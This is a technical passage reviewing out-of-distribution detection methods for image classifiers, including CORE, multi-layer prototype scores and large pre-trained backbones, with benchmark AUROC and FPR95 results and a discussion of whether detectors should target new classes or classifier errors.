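Suppose a class's weight vector points along the first axis and its typical residual along the second. A familiar picture has features (3, 1, 0) and an unfamiliar one has (3, 0, 1). Both have the same logit for that class, the same feature norm and the same angle to the weight vector, but the familiar picture has a membership score of 1 and the unfamiliar one has a score of 0.

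These are average AUROCs over eight OOD datasets for each network. ComboOOD combines Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances.

| Score | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, ImageNet | ViT-B, ImageNet | Swin-B, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.772 | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Membership only | 0.753 | 0.763 | 0.843 | 0.823 | 0.882 |
| CORE | 0.821 | 0.808 | 0.867 | 0.843 | 0.907 |
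| Normalised Mahalanobis | 0.811 | 0.809 | 0.825 | 0.841 | 0.893 |
| ComboOOD | 0.877 | 0.851 | 0.767 | 0.712 | 0.817 |

CORE had the highest average of the 17 detectors tested, 0.849, and avoided the sharp drops seen in several others. It tied for first on the ResNet-50 with SCALE, a method that prunes and rescales activations, but ComboOOD did much better than CORE on CIFAR-100. CORE's average FPR95 was still 59.2%.

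The ImageNet comparison used only about 1% of the training data to fit each detector, which suits CORE because it needs just one direction per class. With all the training data, CORE led the normalised Mahalanobis distance on ViT-B by only 0.3 percentage points, and ComboOOD's AUROC on ViT-B rose from 0.712 to 0.837.

Yang, Kim and Bahk attribute CORE's robustness to its two scores coming from perpendicular parts of the feature vector, which they say makes the scores' failures approximately independent. But perpendicular parts can still vary together, and the energy score isn't confined to one part, because the logits of the other classes can depend on the residual. The two scores were nearly uncorrelated on familiar data in three of the networks, but had a correlation of 0.49 in the WideResNet. Adding the scores also lets a high value on one cancel a warning from the other. A picture two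 standard deviations above average on energy and two below on membership gets a total of zero, the same as an average familiar picture.

CORE makes better use of information already in the features, but this only partly answers the objection. It still measures resemblance to the training features, so it can't separate dogs from cats if their features are identical. According to the paper, CORE performs worse on very similar classes. With a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, its AUROC on CIFAR-10 was 0.774, compared with 0.792 for the energy score alone.

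### Scores from several layers

The probe's shortfall is irreducible only for the layer it was trained on. Each layer computes its output from earlier ones, so the layers leading to the penultimate features can lose a difference between two pictures but can't create one. Consistent with this, Masarczyk and colleagues' probes did better on new classes before the last layers than at the end.

*Prototype Fusion* (Gul, Elmahallawy et al., 2026) computes class means at several depths of a convolutional network. At each depth, it takes the largest cosine similarity between an image's features and any class mean, then averages these values across depths. If two images both score 0.9 at the last layer but 0.9 and 0.5 at an earlier one, their averages are 0.9 and 0.7, so the average separates two images that the last layer alone does not.

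For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, this method had an average AUROC of 0.950, compared with 0.908 for softmax confidence and 0.866 for Mahalanobis distance. It also had the best average on an ImageNet ResNet-50. On a RegNet, it came second to ReAct, 3.5 percentage points behind.

Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025), in *Mysteries of the Deep*, studied networks with broader pre-training and found a less consistent benefit. They tested every layer, using confidence scores rather than distances. The last layer was usually the best single choice. Averaging several layers helped most versions of CLIP but hardly changed ViTs trained on ordinary labels. The best combination of layers differed between familiar datasets.

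One method selects layers without unfamiliar data by choosing the combination whose scores on familiar pictures are most concentrated. In one CLIP model, this lowered the average FPR95 from 42.3% to 30.7%, but raised FPR95 on SUN, a set of scene photographs, from 37.4% to 45.6%. Concentrated scores don't guarantee good detection, since a score that gave every picture the same value would be perfectly concentrated but couldn't distinguish familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones.

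Feature-based methods can also use earlier layers, which weakens the claim that no such method can recover information the penultimate features have lost. But someone still has to choose the layers, and in-distribution data don't fully determine which ones matter.

### Features from broader training

Pre-training on more varied images addresses the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar features more directly, because it encourages the network to learn distinctions that the final labels don't require. Li and colleagues tested 12 networks up to ViT-G/14, a very large DINOv2 model. On ImageNet-OOD, the FPR95 of the largest logit fell from 80.4% in a ResNet-50 to 44.8% in ViT-G/14. Even in ViT-G/14, a linear probe's AUROC was more than 0.05 below a perfect score. The best of six ordinary detectors did worse than the probe in every network.

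They also compared 54 networks using softmax confidence. Its AUROC on ImageNet-OOD rose roughly in line with ImageNet accuracy up to about 75%, after which the pre-training data mattered more. The AUROC was much higher for networks pre-trained on ImageNet-21K, the source of the ImageNet-OOD pictures, but this is little evidence of how they would handle classes missing from their pre-training data.

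Broad pre-training therefore reduces the overlap problem more than the other replies do, but it doesn't identify which directions to use. In most of the 12 networks, using unfamiliar data to choose the components still closed much of the gap between the best detector and the probe.

### What should a detector catch?

Li and colleagues judge detectors by whether they identify the source of an input. Someone who uses a classifier may care more about whether its answer is wrong. In *ImageNet-OOD*, Yang and colleagues call out-of-distribution detection "notoriously ill-defined" and distinguish detecting new classes from detecting failures.

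Which detector looks better can depend on whether we judge them on finding new classes or on finding the classifier's errors. Suppose a classifier receives 900 pictures of familiar classes, of which it mislabels 90, and 100 pictures of new classes, all of which it will mislabel. Detector A flags 60 of the new pictures and all 90 mislabelled familiar ones. Detector B flags 90 of the new pictures and 60 familiar ones that the classifier labelled correctly. B finds more of the new pictures, but A catches 150 of the 190 errors and B only 90.

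*A Noisy Elephant in the Room* (2024) says that existing detectors are poor at separating misclassified familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, and that this limitation has been overlooked. It matters if the two need different responses, such as correcting a label or adding a new class, but much less if a person will review every flagged picture anyway. *Unified Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) builds the distinction into its metrics by counting shifted pictures separately according to whether the network classifies them correctly.

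Li and colleagues warn against treating every shift as a reason to reject an input. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, along with extra images on which it had to be uncertain. This improved detection of most new classes but lowered accuracy on shifted images of the original classes by more than ten percentage points. A hospital with a new scanner would probably prefer a classifier that still works on the scanner's images to one that reliably flags them as unfamiliar.

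Judging detectors by the errors they catch doesn't help the case for distance much, though. Softmax scores detected mistakes better than distance did in *ImageNet-OOD*, and better than feature density did in Postels and colleagues' tests. The case for distance is stronger when the aim is to find inputs that none of the classifier's labels fit.

The user has to decide what counts as new. Li and colleagues imagine training data with 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common, and so are the breeds within each, any one dog breed is 100 times rarer than any one cat breed. A model of how common each breed is would therefore rate every dog as far more unusual than every cat. To detect other species, a user needs features that leave out breed, but detecting unknown breeds requires that information. The training data is the same in both cases, so it can't determine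 which differences should count.
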